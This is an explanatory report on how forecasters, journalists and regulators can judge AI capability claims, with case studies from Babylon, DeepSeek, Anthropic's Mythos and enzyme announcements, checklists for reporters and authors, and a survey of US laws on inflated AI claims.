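For the paper, three GPs separately judged whether advice from the AI and seven doctors about where to seek care was safe. They rated the AI's advice safe 90%, 81% and 90% of the time, while the doctors averaged about 89%, 75% and 87%. The AI did slightly better than the average doctor with all three judges, but two of the seven doctors beat it with all three. The AI's score varied by up to nine points depending on the judge, which is more than its lead over the average doctor.

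The Royal College objected. Its vice-chair, Martin Marshall, accepted that an app might pass a knowledge test but said real cases don't always have "cut and dried" answers (ITPro's *Doctors reject AI chatbot that is 'more accurate than a GP'*). Babylon's Mobasher Butt replied that the company had never claimed an algorithm could do what a GP does (MobiHealthNews). That is a fair reading of the small print, but the phrase "on-par with practising clinicians" suggests something much closer to that claim. Later that year, three researchers who study medical software argued in *The Lancet* that Babylon's study gave no convincing evidence that the system would outperform doctors in realistic use, and that the system might do much worse.

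Matt Hancock became health secretary less than two weeks after the announcement and enthusiastically supported Babylon. By the end of November, opponents had accused him of breaking the ministerial code by endorsing the company's app, as The BMJ reported. But Hancock already used the app, according to pharmaphorum's *Will Babylon’s app ever speak doctors’ language?*, and Babylon was already working with the National Health Service when it announced the exam result (Jackson, 2018, *'High-performing' cyberdoc puts British GPs on defensive*). It isn't clear that Hancock relied on the score. He liked the product and wanted more technology in the health service, so he would probably have backed it anyway.

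### DeepSeek's six million dollars

The Chinese company DeepSeek made a careful claim about the cost of training its V3 language model, but others repeated it less carefully. In its technical report on V3, published in December 2024, DeepSeek put the training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company explained that this covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments.

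In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and its app went to the top of the American download charts. On 27 January shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Many news stories that week reported that DeepSeek had built its chatbot for under $6 million, and compared this with the billions that American companies were spending. But the $6 million figure covered only the computing for one training run, while the billions included long-term investment in chips and data centers.

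Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that week that one of the company's recent models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He runs a competitor, but if his figure is right, the like-for-like gap in training costs was perhaps five- or tenfold, and some of that was the ordinary fall in costs over time.

President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry and welcomed the prospect of much cheaper AI, so the cost claim reached the top of government. Its effect on investors is harder to isolate. The $5.576 million figure had been public for a month without causing a panic, which suggests that R1's quality and the app's sudden popularity caused much of the sell-off. R1 was a good model that anyone could download, so some sell-off would probably have happened even if every story had included the caveat, though leaving it out may have made the sell-off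 worse. Nvidia's shares rose almost nine percent the next day and reached new records that summer. Cheaper AI can also increase demand for chips, so investors would have had no obvious reason to sell even if the model really had cost $6 million.

### The materials paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a preprint about 1,018 scientists at a large American company. It reported that scientists given an AI tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that the best scientists gained far more than the weakest. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it in the press. Economists and commentators cited it as rare evidence that AI was speeding up science.

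In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn. It explained that the paper was affecting discussions and projections about AI and science even though no journal had published it.

This was a false result rather than an overclaim under the definitions used here, because the abstract matched the tables. Readers could have caught the problem only by asking where the data came from, and a computer scientist with experience in materials research did raise doubts that January.

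No law or large investment is known to have depended on the paper. Other studies had already found that AI helped people with writing and customer service, so economists would have believed that AI raised productivity even without this paper. There was much less evidence for the more specific belief that AI was already transforming industrial research, and that belief should have weakened in May 2025. Anyone who had used the 44% figure in a growth forecast had to remove it.

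### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says AI models are better than "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The new model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use to help them repair their systems before other companies built similar models.

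Outsiders couldn't check most of this at first. Publishing unrepaired flaws would have helped attackers, so for many of them Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the details. Once the details are public, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that Anthropic had them in April. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash how serious a flaw is. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an expert who didn't doubt some of the results but thought the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't test the model and the role of human helpers was unclear.

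#### What officials did

Officials acted without waiting for tests. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of America's largest banks to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of Canada held a similar meeting that Friday. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators.

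Anthropic's claim prompted these meetings, since the officials named the model. But Anthropic had been talking to the US government about Mythos before the launch, so American officials may have seen better evidence than the public had.

European banks had no access to the model, but Frank Elderson, a senior supervisor at the European Central Bank (ECB), told them in May that this was "not an excuse for inaction" (Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026)). By then, large American banks with access were hurrying to fix scores of weaknesses the model had found.

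The warning became broader as it passed from one official body to another. On 15 May, the British Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said that "current frontier AI models" were already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve. Anthropic had said much the same about one model that it was keeping off the market. The three bodies added that they were not introducing new expectations for firms, so the strong wording had little legal effect.

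In July the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, issued a formal warning. *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (ESRB, 2026) reports that its General Board had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. On the day of the warning, the ECB wrote to the banks it supervises, asking for action plans by 31 October. The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), doesn't mention Mythos and describes a long-term shift rather than a risk "tied to any single tool". To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on banks' computer systems by five months.

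The announcement helped change policy in Washington. Trump's administration had taken a hands-off approach to AI, but in May Hassett said the government had to build a system for testing models like Mythos, which he called "the first of them" (Insurance Journal (2026)). On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) links the change in policy to Mythos. The order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names no company and rules out compulsory licensing.

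Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff, and the company responded by switching the models off for everyone (Fortune (2026)). DW reported that the department lifted the controls about three weeks later. The ESRB noted that this official response to the danger had, in the meantime, effectively halted Project Glasswing, the main effort to repair the flaws.

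#### What the tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was among the first outsiders to publish tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level security exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

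With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 11% to 60%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) uses the institute's results with less of that caution. Its executive summary describes the models as reportedly able to carry out "fully automated attacks on complex systems" and does not mention that the tests had no defenders, though the report does acknowledge in a footnote that there was little real-world data. By July the ESRB also had other evidence, including later tests in which Mythos did better,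 so its stronger wording may have been close to accurate.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed all the public evidence. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws, which Epoch AI treated as separate claims.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into a single scale of how well models exploit software flaws. Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the recent trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were about equal. Epoch AI attributed this to limitations in the tests, because several early ones had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and others were so easy that both models scored close to the maximum. Some of the scores used in the scale came from Anthropic and OpenAI themselves, so it isn't a fully independent re-evaluation.

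The evidence on finding flaws was more ambiguous. Across 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. In early June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 in total. But the partners had also received up to $100 million to spend on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same effort. When Mythos Preview examined curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, it found one minor flaw. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at this than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks its real advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better identifies the flaws that matter, which saves people a lot of time.

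Half of Anthropic's claim held up well, and the other half remained uncertain. Rob Wiblin of the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, who had made an early video about the danger, was "50/50" on whether people had overstated it (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*). Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities "aren't just 'hype'" and that organisations would need to repair flaws much faster if they became widely available.

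#### What would have happened without the announcement

Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) quotes one source as saying that the American testing plan was in preparation before Mythos came out. Epoch AI's estimate gives a rough guide to when the other official responses would have come without Mythos. If Mythos Preview was seven months early, ordinary progress would have produced a similar model by about November 2026, and GPT-5.5 would have given regulators a reason to worry sooner than that. They would probably have sent banks much the same letters later in the year. The urgent meetings in April would not have taken place, and the banks would have had less time to prepare.

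### The NSA and the codebreakers

Officials reacted to a different kind of evidence in late 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had seriously weakened a proposed digital signature scheme and improved an attack on a reduced version of the most common encryption method. Neither result affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a result like the first is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code to see whether it works. A small theoretical speed-up often takes an expert to check, even when it comes with a Lean proof.

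Meanwhile, the laboratories had been telling the government about unpublished work. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. The NSA then publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption, sooner than even the companies had expected.

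It's unclear whether all the laboratories paused. Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings.

Outsiders can't apply the evidence test to secret results. But the NSA employs some of the world's best cryptographers and doesn't need to rely on a company's description of the results, so its alarm is better evidence than a bank regulator's would be. It is still not conclusive, because the statement that more computing power would "plausibly" break encryption is a forecast. The agency had been telling organisations for years to move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and the AI results seem to have made that request more urgent.

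### What a false alarm costs

A regulator who hears a warning like Anthropic's has to weigh the risk of acting on a false warning against the risk of ignoring a true one. Suppose that emergency repairs at every bank would cost $2 billion and that, if the warning is true, they would reduce the damage from attacks from $20 billion to $10 billion. These figures are invented, but $20 billion is 4% of Anthropic's rough estimate of what cybercrime costs the world each year, which is $500 billion.

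| | Warning is true | Warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Act now** | $12 billion ($2 billion for repairs, $10 billion in damage) | $2 billion |
| **Do nothing** | $20 billion | $0 |

If *p* is the probability that the warning is true, acting costs 2 + 10*p* billion dollars on average and doing nothing costs 20*p* billion. The two are equal when *p* is 20%, and above that the regulator should act, even though the warning may well be false. The forecaster in an earlier example, who gave a boastful company's claim a 43% chance of being true, should act on it because acting would cost $6.3 billion on average and doing nothing $8.6 billion. At 10%, doing nothing is cheaper, at $2 billion against $3 billion.

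Testing first may be better than either. If a test detects a real danger 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time, a regulator who starts with a 43% probability that the danger is real and acts only on a positive result will face an average cost of about $5.6 billion, $0.7 billion less than acting at once. That saving has to cover the cost of the test and of any attacks during the wait. A two-week test could easily be worth it, but a year-long one almost certainly wouldn't be.

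Whether a policy response is justified also depends on how disruptive it is. Bessent and Powell's meeting took an afternoon of a few executives' time, so it would have been sensible even if there was only a small chance that Mythos was dangerous. The export controls deprived Anthropic's customers of its best models for weeks, so they needed a much better justification.

### Do false alarms make officials stop listening?

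People often worry that a false alarm may make officials ignore the next warning, and the table leaves out this cost. If it adds $3 billion to the cost of acting on a false alarm, the regulator should act only when the probability is above 38%, rather than 20%. It is an open question whether the effect is that large or exists at all.

The best evidence on how false alarms affect responses to later warnings comes from tornadoes. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths. Other researchers have surveyed residents and found little or no such effect. Regulators may also respond differently from people deciding whether to take shelter, since they have staff who can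 investigate a warning.

For AI, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. ALPAC and the Lighthill report show that officials can turn against a field after disappointment, but those cases involved broken promises rather than false warnings. GPT-2 is a closer example. OpenAI withheld the full language model in February 2019 because it feared misuse, then released it that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have cited the episode ever since as a case of crying wolf. Yet officials called in the bankers on the day Mythos was announced, which suggests that the episode had not badly damaged the laboratories' credibility.

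They might have reacted even more strongly without GPT-2. The Trump administration had also dismissed earlier safety proposals, according to Axios. Weariness with warnings may explain some of that, but opposition to regulation explains it at least as well. Some discounting is also reasonable, since a company that has been wrong before deserves less trust. But officials make a mistake when they discount a warning that comes with much better evidence than the last one did.

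### Are safety warnings a form of advertising?

Many critics think that warnings about powerful AI are really promotion. A company that calls its product too dangerous to release is also telling investors how powerful the product is. The expert quoted by Marcus thought that Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden", and the company had a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably risky. That week, OpenAI made an announcement that could serve both purposes, saying that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first.

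Restricting access to a model also makes the claim about it harder to check, which is a reason for suspicion. The restriction can help sales too, because the partners who try the model for free are some of the world's richest potential customers.

Still, several facts count against the theory that it is all advertising. Keeping a product off the market costs money, and Anthropic's warnings probably contributed to the government's decision to shut off its next models for three weeks, which no marketing department would have planned. People outside Anthropic also found the caution reasonable. Simon Willison wrote on the day of the launch that the restriction "sounds necessary to me" (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

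The cryptography warnings are the hardest to explain as publicity. The laboratories gave them to the NSA in private, and according to VandeHei they stayed secret for months. A company might do this to win favour with the government, but a secret warning can't impress the public. Laboratories have also played down dangers they could have advertised, as OpenAI arguably did with its "not significant" result on GPT-4 and biological weapons.

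A company's motives matter most when there is no other evidence for its claim. Before anyone had tested Mythos Preview, it made sense to discount Anthropic's claim because the company stood to gain from it. Its motives mattered much less after the AI Security Institute and Epoch AI published their results. Anthropic's warning was probably both sincere and good for business, but the company's motives did not affect how many steps the model completed in the institute's simulation.

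## How should forecasters, journalists and regulators judge a capability report?

The most useful thing to find out about a new capability report is how anyone could test it. Finding this out usually takes a few minutes and requires no expertise in AI.

### Sorting claims by how people can check them

1. Write out the whole claim: the system and its version, the task, the conditions and the comparator. If there is no task, the statement is just enthusiasm and there is nothing to check.
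2. Split the claim into parts. "Our AI discovered X by itself" makes at least three claims: that X is real, that it is new and that the AI had no help.
3. Compare each part with the baseline document.
4. Find the row of the table below that fits each part.
5. Note what is still open, and pick a date to look again.

| How people can check it | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
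| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement is true | Whether it matches the original problem, whether the result is new, how much people helped |
| Released weights | Anyone can rerun the same model for as long as copies exist | Whether the test questions were in the training data, whether the launch used better prompts or tools |
| Public access | Anyone can test what the company sells today | Whether this is the model in the announcement, whether it will be there next month |
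| Outside test under agreement | Someone other than the claimant got the result | What the testers couldn't try or publish, how long they had, who paid |
| Demonstration only | The system succeeded at least once, if the account is honest | How many attempts failed, how much people helped |
| No agreed test | Nothing yet | What the claim means |

The rows are ordered roughly from strongest to weakest, but even the first is strong for only part of a claim. For example, the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result settled whether the result was correct but did not resolve the dispute over credit.

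A demonstration of one working attack on a web browser is enough to show that a model can produce such an attack, but not how often it succeeds. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and the public may see only a successful attempt.

These steps are only advice. Nobody has tested whether readers who follow them judge claims better than readers who don't.

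### Did Claude discover an enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic introduced a new biology laboratory and its first result. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) said that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system and that its pattern was "reminiscent of CRISPR", the basis of modern gene editing.

The baseline document is *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues that no journal has reviewed. The six scientists, all at Anthropic, were interested in reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 received one brief, to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion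 protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task, and a second reviewed it. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents found about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

The result came from a side investigation. An agent reading raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats and searched the literature for anything similar. The system, which Anthropic calls ART, is found in jumbo phages, which are very large viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 repeats.

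Yoon and colleagues found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they probably do something. But the researchers haven't shown that the enzyme is active, and they don't know what the system does for the virus. ART resembles CRISPR in its layout but lacks the cas genes that CRISPR systems carry nearby.

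| Part of the claim | How people can check it | State in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The repeats exist and produce RNA | Other laboratories can examine phage DNA and RNA | Good evidence, not yet peer reviewed |
| The system works somewhat like CRISPR | Laboratory experiments | Not shown |
| It is new | Published papers, other teams' dated records | No earlier publication known, but others had seen it |
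| Claude found it by itself | Anthropic's own records | Demonstration only |

#### The biologists' objections

One objection is to the word "discovered". MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) describes a widely shared post in which the biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), Harrington wants AI companies to set a high standard now, so that people will appreciate it when an AI finds a fundamentally new biological mechanism.

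The history of CRISPR partly supports both sides. Researchers described its repeats in 1987, showed in 2007 that it worked as a bacterial immune system, and turned it into a gene-editing tool in 2012. ART is at the 1987 stage. People call the 1987 finding a discovery, but most strange repeats never prove as important as CRISPR, and Anthropic's announcement encourages readers to think of the later stages. MIT Technology Review itself described the agents' work as laboratory grunt work, but added that cutting 200,000 candidates down to a few is legitimate science, and that it is notable when a general-purpose chatbot does it.

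The second objection is to the word "novel". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, an expert at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched research his team had been sharing with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which collects the statements on both sides, reports that Mestre's team first came across the enzymes in 2022 and had known about the repeats for over a year, but hadn't published. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems."

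Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART. Its original post had acknowledged that earlier studies identified the enzyme itself. So "novel" seems right if it means absent from the published literature, which is how scientists usually settle priority, but wrong if it means that nobody had noticed the system before. The word has a narrow meaning for specialists, but other readers take it to mean something more impressive, as they do with "open" on Thomas Bloom's website.

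Mestre, who has stopped using Claude, also worried that his team's conversations had helped to train the model. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. Outsiders can't check these claims, just as they couldn't in the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

#### How much did people do?

Anthropic's announcement and its technical report differ on how much its scientists contributed, according to the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes. In the announcement, the company wrote that its scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". In the technical report, the scientists wrote that the search ran "without human intervention" but that in a second phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei's description of the system as found "mostly, though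 not entirely, by Claude" is closer to the technical report.

The announcement's headline scores 3 (unaided) on the autonomy scale. The evidence supports a 3 for spotting the repeats and a 2 (supervised) for the analysis that followed, so the headline is defensible if the discovery was spotting the repeats. The sentence about the initial prompt and the lab work looks like an overclaim, unless Anthropic was referring only to the search.

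News outlets made claims of different strength about the same work. *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, described Claude as a helper. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, called the work a major advancement because the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own". Constantin stated in the headline that the system's function was unknown, so even a hurried reader would see it.

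In August, Anthropic had made a claim that was easier to check: that Claude had designed proteins that bind tightly to chosen targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside firms made and tested the designs. One of them, Adaptyv, wrote that Claude matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks. Adaptyv sells laboratory tests to people who design proteins with AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But it and Anthropic released the sequences and the data, so any laboratory that doubts the result can make the same proteins and test whether they bind.

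### Has the AGI era begun?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can learn and reason roughly as broadly as people can. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on the release of GPT-6 Astra. Brockman predicted that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about the time he was speaking, adding, "I think it might be about this model."

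This claim fails at the first step of the procedure because it doesn't specify a task, level of performance or comparator. It is a forecast about what people will say later. Brockman hedged it, though the headline is firmer than the quotation. Under the definitions used here it isn't an overclaim, since no evidence available today could contradict it.

Live Science also reports that outside researchers object that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. The gap between 63% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 supports their objection. But low scores would count against AGI only if people had agreed which scores AGI requires, and the lack of an agreed test isn't evidence that Astra is weak.

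A reader who wants to check a claim of AGI has to pick a definition first. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Researchers could test that one occupation at a time by comparing a system with experienced workers on real tasks, which would take far more than a set of benchmarks. Money depended on the term in OpenAI and Microsoft's agreement of October 2025, which required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

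### For forecasters: rules that an announcement can't satisfy

A forecasting question should require evidence from someone other than the claimant. Here is an invented example:

> The question resolves yes if, by 31 December 2027, a model that any paying customer can use scores at least 80% on test T, for no more than $10 per task, in a run by an organisation that doesn't develop the model. The result must still stand 30 days after publication. If nobody has run the test by 31 December 2027, the question is void.

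Each condition would have prevented a past confusion. The first excludes previews that are never released to the public, such as the version of o3 that OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024. The cost limit excludes scores that take thousands of dollars per puzzle to achieve. The Erdős posts of October 2025 would have failed the 30-day condition. For a mathematical result, the question could instead require a public Lean proof and confirmation from two named mathematicians unconnected with the company that the formal statement matches the problem.

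The last condition matters because a test can stop being run. A well-known question on the forecasting site Metaculus asks when a "weakly general" AI will arrive, and one of its criteria is passing a Turing test of the kind that would win a silver Loebner Prize. The contest was last held in 2019, so whoever resolves the question has to judge what would have won.

Stricter rules produce fewer wrong answers overall, but they miss more real milestones. The boastful company in the earlier example announces 90% of the milestones it has reached and 30% of those it hasn't, and 20% of the milestones in question are real. If announcements settle the question, 24% of questions wrongly resolve yes and 2% wrongly resolve no. Suppose the rules also require a retest that detects a real capability 90% of the time and wrongly confirms a missing one 10% of the time. Then only 2.4% of questions wrongly resolve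 yes, while 3.8% wrongly resolve no, and total errors fall from 26% to about 6%.

Forecasters who care about announcements themselves, perhaps because they expect markets to react, can forecast separately whether a company will claim the milestone and whether an outsider will confirm it. The gap between the two forecasts would show how much they expect the company to exaggerate. Nobody seems to have counted how often loosely written forecasting questions have resolved wrongly.

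### For journalists: eighteen pitfalls

Kapoor and Narayanan analysed more than 50 articles from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, then compiled a checklist for reporters in *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* (2022). They sort the pitfalls into four groups, which the right-hand column applies to the enzyme story.

| Group | Pitfalls | In the enzyme story |
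|---|---|---|
| Flawed comparisons with people | (1) Describing AI as acting independently, (2) pictures of robots, (3) likening AI to human intelligence or (4) to human skills | Did Claude do the analysis alone? |
| Exaggerated, false or untestable claims | (5) Hyperbole, (6) comparisons with historic transformations, (7) unsupported predictions, (8) false claims of progress, (9) misreported studies, (10) grand terms for ordinary operations | Does the CRISPR comparison rest on more than layout? |
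| Self-interested sources | (11) Treating company staff or the tool's researchers as neutral, (12) reusing publicity language | Has anyone outside Anthropic commented independently? |
| Missing limitations | (13) No limitations, (14) limitations at the end, (15) critics presented as mere sceptics, (16) human labour left out, (17) numbers without uncertainty, (18) calling AI an inscrutable black box | Is the unknown function near the top? Who did the laboratory work? |

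Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the finding "genuinely intriguing". A reporter who uses the quotation should mention that it comes from Anthropic's own post.

Kapoor and Narayanan found 19 problems in their worst example, a 2019 New York Times feature about Bakpax, a product for marking schoolwork. Nearly all of the feature's sources were company spokespeople, and it played down the work teachers did to keep the system running. Bakpax shut down in 2022. They also criticise a CNN story headlined "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease", because the study behind it found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices.

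Some of the list's advice no longer holds. Pitfall 1 warned reporters against describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, which was good advice in 2022. But in 2026 agents searched a database for 21.5 hours without human input, and a reporter who refused to say so would understate what they can do. Pitfall 4 also goes too far in treating all comparisons with human skill as misleading, since AlphaGo's match was a fair comparison.

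All eighteen pitfalls concern hype or inadequate scrutiny, and none covers writing "AI can't do this" on the basis of an old model. A nineteenth could be omitting the name and date of any model that failed. The pitfalls come from real articles, but no study has tested whether journalists who use the list write more accurate stories. More cautious press releases got no less coverage in the British trial, so journalists needn't assume that caution will lose readers' interest.

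### For authors and editors: VERSIO-AI

Medical journals have reporting standards for trials of AI, for models that predict disease and for studies of diagnostic accuracy. One of them, TRIPOD-LLM, has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that none of these standards covers the most common kind of study, in which researchers test a named, off-the-shelf language model on a practical task. They propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, focused on the settings that can change the result of such a study.

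Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical study of GPT-4o mini whose abstract claims that language models fail at diagnosis. The abstract should specify "GPT-4o mini, reasoning off, no tools, no web search", which is short enough to fit in any abstract. They want editors and reviewers to enforce the checklist and funders to make grants conditional on it. They have also built a website where readers can paste in a paper's identifier and see how its models compared with the best available.

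The checklist can't make an old result current, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that it assesses only what researchers choose to report. Researchers also can't report what developers withhold from them, and the average score on an index of developer transparency recently fell from 58 to 40.

VERSIO-AI is a candidate specification open for public comment, so there is no evidence yet that it works. CONSORT, an older checklist for clinical trials, gives some idea of what to expect. Trial reports tend to be more complete in journals that endorse it, but a randomised experiment published in 2023 found that reminding peer reviewers of its most important items made no clear difference. Editors who adopt VERSIO-AI should probably have their own staff check papers against it and return any that leave items blank.

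### What does the law cover?

American law punishes some inflated claims about AI, but mostly when the claimant is selling a product or shares.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, and it expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, which is close to the evidence test. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay of advertising "the world's first robot lawyer" without ever testing whether the product performed like a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was only 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance.

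The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) deals with statements that mislead investors. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by claiming that a system for taking drive-through orders removed the need for human order-takers, when people had to step in on most orders.

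Laboratories that sell shares to the public take on more of this risk. The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 has nearly 100 pages on risks to investors (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use*). If a registration statement for new shares contains an important false claim, buyers can generally sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. Investors who sue over a blog post usually have to show intent or recklessness. Courts also tend to dismiss vague boasts as "puffery", and would probably treat Brockman's remark about AGI that way.

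The new state laws on frontier AI are about safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident, for example by carrying out a cyberattack or helping with a biological weapon, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

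New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The version legislators passed in June 2025 also banned knowingly false or materially misleading statements in or about the required documents. They have since agreed to changes that bring the act closer to California's law. In Illinois, SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes these as audits of catastrophic risk.

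| Law | Would it cover an inflated milestone? |
|---|---|
| FTC rules on advertising | Yes, if the claim helps to sell a product and lacks a reasonable basis |
| Securities law | Yes, if the claim is specific and would matter to investors |
| California SB 53 | Only if the claim is about catastrophic risk |
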